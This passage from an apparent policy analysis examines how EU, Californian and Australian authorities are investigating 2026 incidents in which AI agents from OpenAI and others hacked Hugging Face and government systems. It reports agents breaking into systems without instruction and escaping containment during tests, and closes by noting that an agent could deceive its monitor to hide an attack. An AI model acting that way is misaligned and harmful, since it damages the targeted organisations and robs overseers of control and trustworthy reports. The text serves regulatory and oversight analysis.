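| Request information | First requests in August, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluate a model | None |
| Order corrective steps or restrict market access | None |
| Impose a fine | None |

In its first requests for information under the EU AI Act, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests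 for information*.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. They still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had therefore asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

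Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that investigations could follow. Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office won't use its stronger powers. But several civil-society groups want it to escalate to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

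The AI Office's power over a laboratory's internal tests is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption puts incidents during internal tests beyond the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The research model that attacked Hugging Face was never on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

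The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so an accidental escape fits it poorly. Removal from the market also wouldn't affect a model that a company uses only internally.

### American investigations

Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November lawsuit, California's first major case against OpenAI, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. It makes no claim under SB 53, the state's frontier-model law, and there appears to have been no public enforcement of that law by early December. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, which apply to failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting a covered incident. A company can lose control of an agent without committing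 any of these violations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The unfair-competition claim generally doesn't require proof that the company intended to deceive anyone, and Bonta doesn't have to show that an employee wanted the agents to break in. The suit therefore illustrates how a conduct-based rule can avoid the main difficulty under the CFAA.

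OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has investigated openly, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state still has to obtain evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The lawsuit may help because a court can order both sides to exchange relevant documents before trial.

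The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than OpenAI spends each day searching its logs. A court that counted every person the company had misled might impose a much larger penalty. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change how it tests agents could matter more than the penalty.

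Other investigations were at an earlier stage. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress have signalled that, once they take control in January, they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### Developers abroad

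Australia's inquiry could question Kwon because he chose to fly to Sydney. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Extraditing someone for a crime is even harder because prosecutors must first identify a suspect and find evidence of their state of mind.

A government has more influence over a foreign company that wants to sell in its market. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the EU fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July under its online-safety law. The EU could fine foreign companies under the AI Act in the same way. A government can also fine foreign companies for their conduct without a capability-based trigger, but a capability-based rule lets it require safeguards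 for access to its market before anyone is harmed.

Such fines may have political consequences. When the EU announced an €890 million competition fine against Google, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A government also cannot use market access to influence a company that has no customers or property in its territory. If such a company's agents carried out an attack, the victim's government would depend on help from the company's own government.

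### Published weights

An open-weight model is easier to inspect than a closed one. A regulator can download the weights and run its own tests without asking the developer, though it won't learn how the developer trained the model. The regulator can also punish an identifiable developer for skipping a required test, but that won't recover copies people have already downloaded.

A conduct-based rule can still apply after a model is published if someone uses a copy to commit a crime. But the developer has no logs of that use, so investigators may have to find the user's computer before they can establish what the user meant to do. If an agent on that computer broke into a system without being instructed to, investigators would also face the problem of intent.

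### More agents than anyone can supervise

Having many agents adds more work to an investigation of intent than to a check on capability. To establish who knew about a break-in, investigators must find the relevant run among perhaps billions and then compare it with what employees saw. A regulator can test one model and the containment around it, and the findings will apply to many agents. However, the test may miss rare behaviour that appears only when thousands of agents work together.

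Automated monitoring can help enforce both triggers. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, whereas Services Australia had waited 83 days. No court had yet punished OpenAI, so the faster notice was probably due more to public pressure and the company's own alarm than to a legal sanction.

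The ability to supervise agents may not last. California's complaint cites OpenAI research, published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same problem. An agent that deceives the AI system monitoring it could hide both an attack and the failure of the safeguards meant to prevent it.
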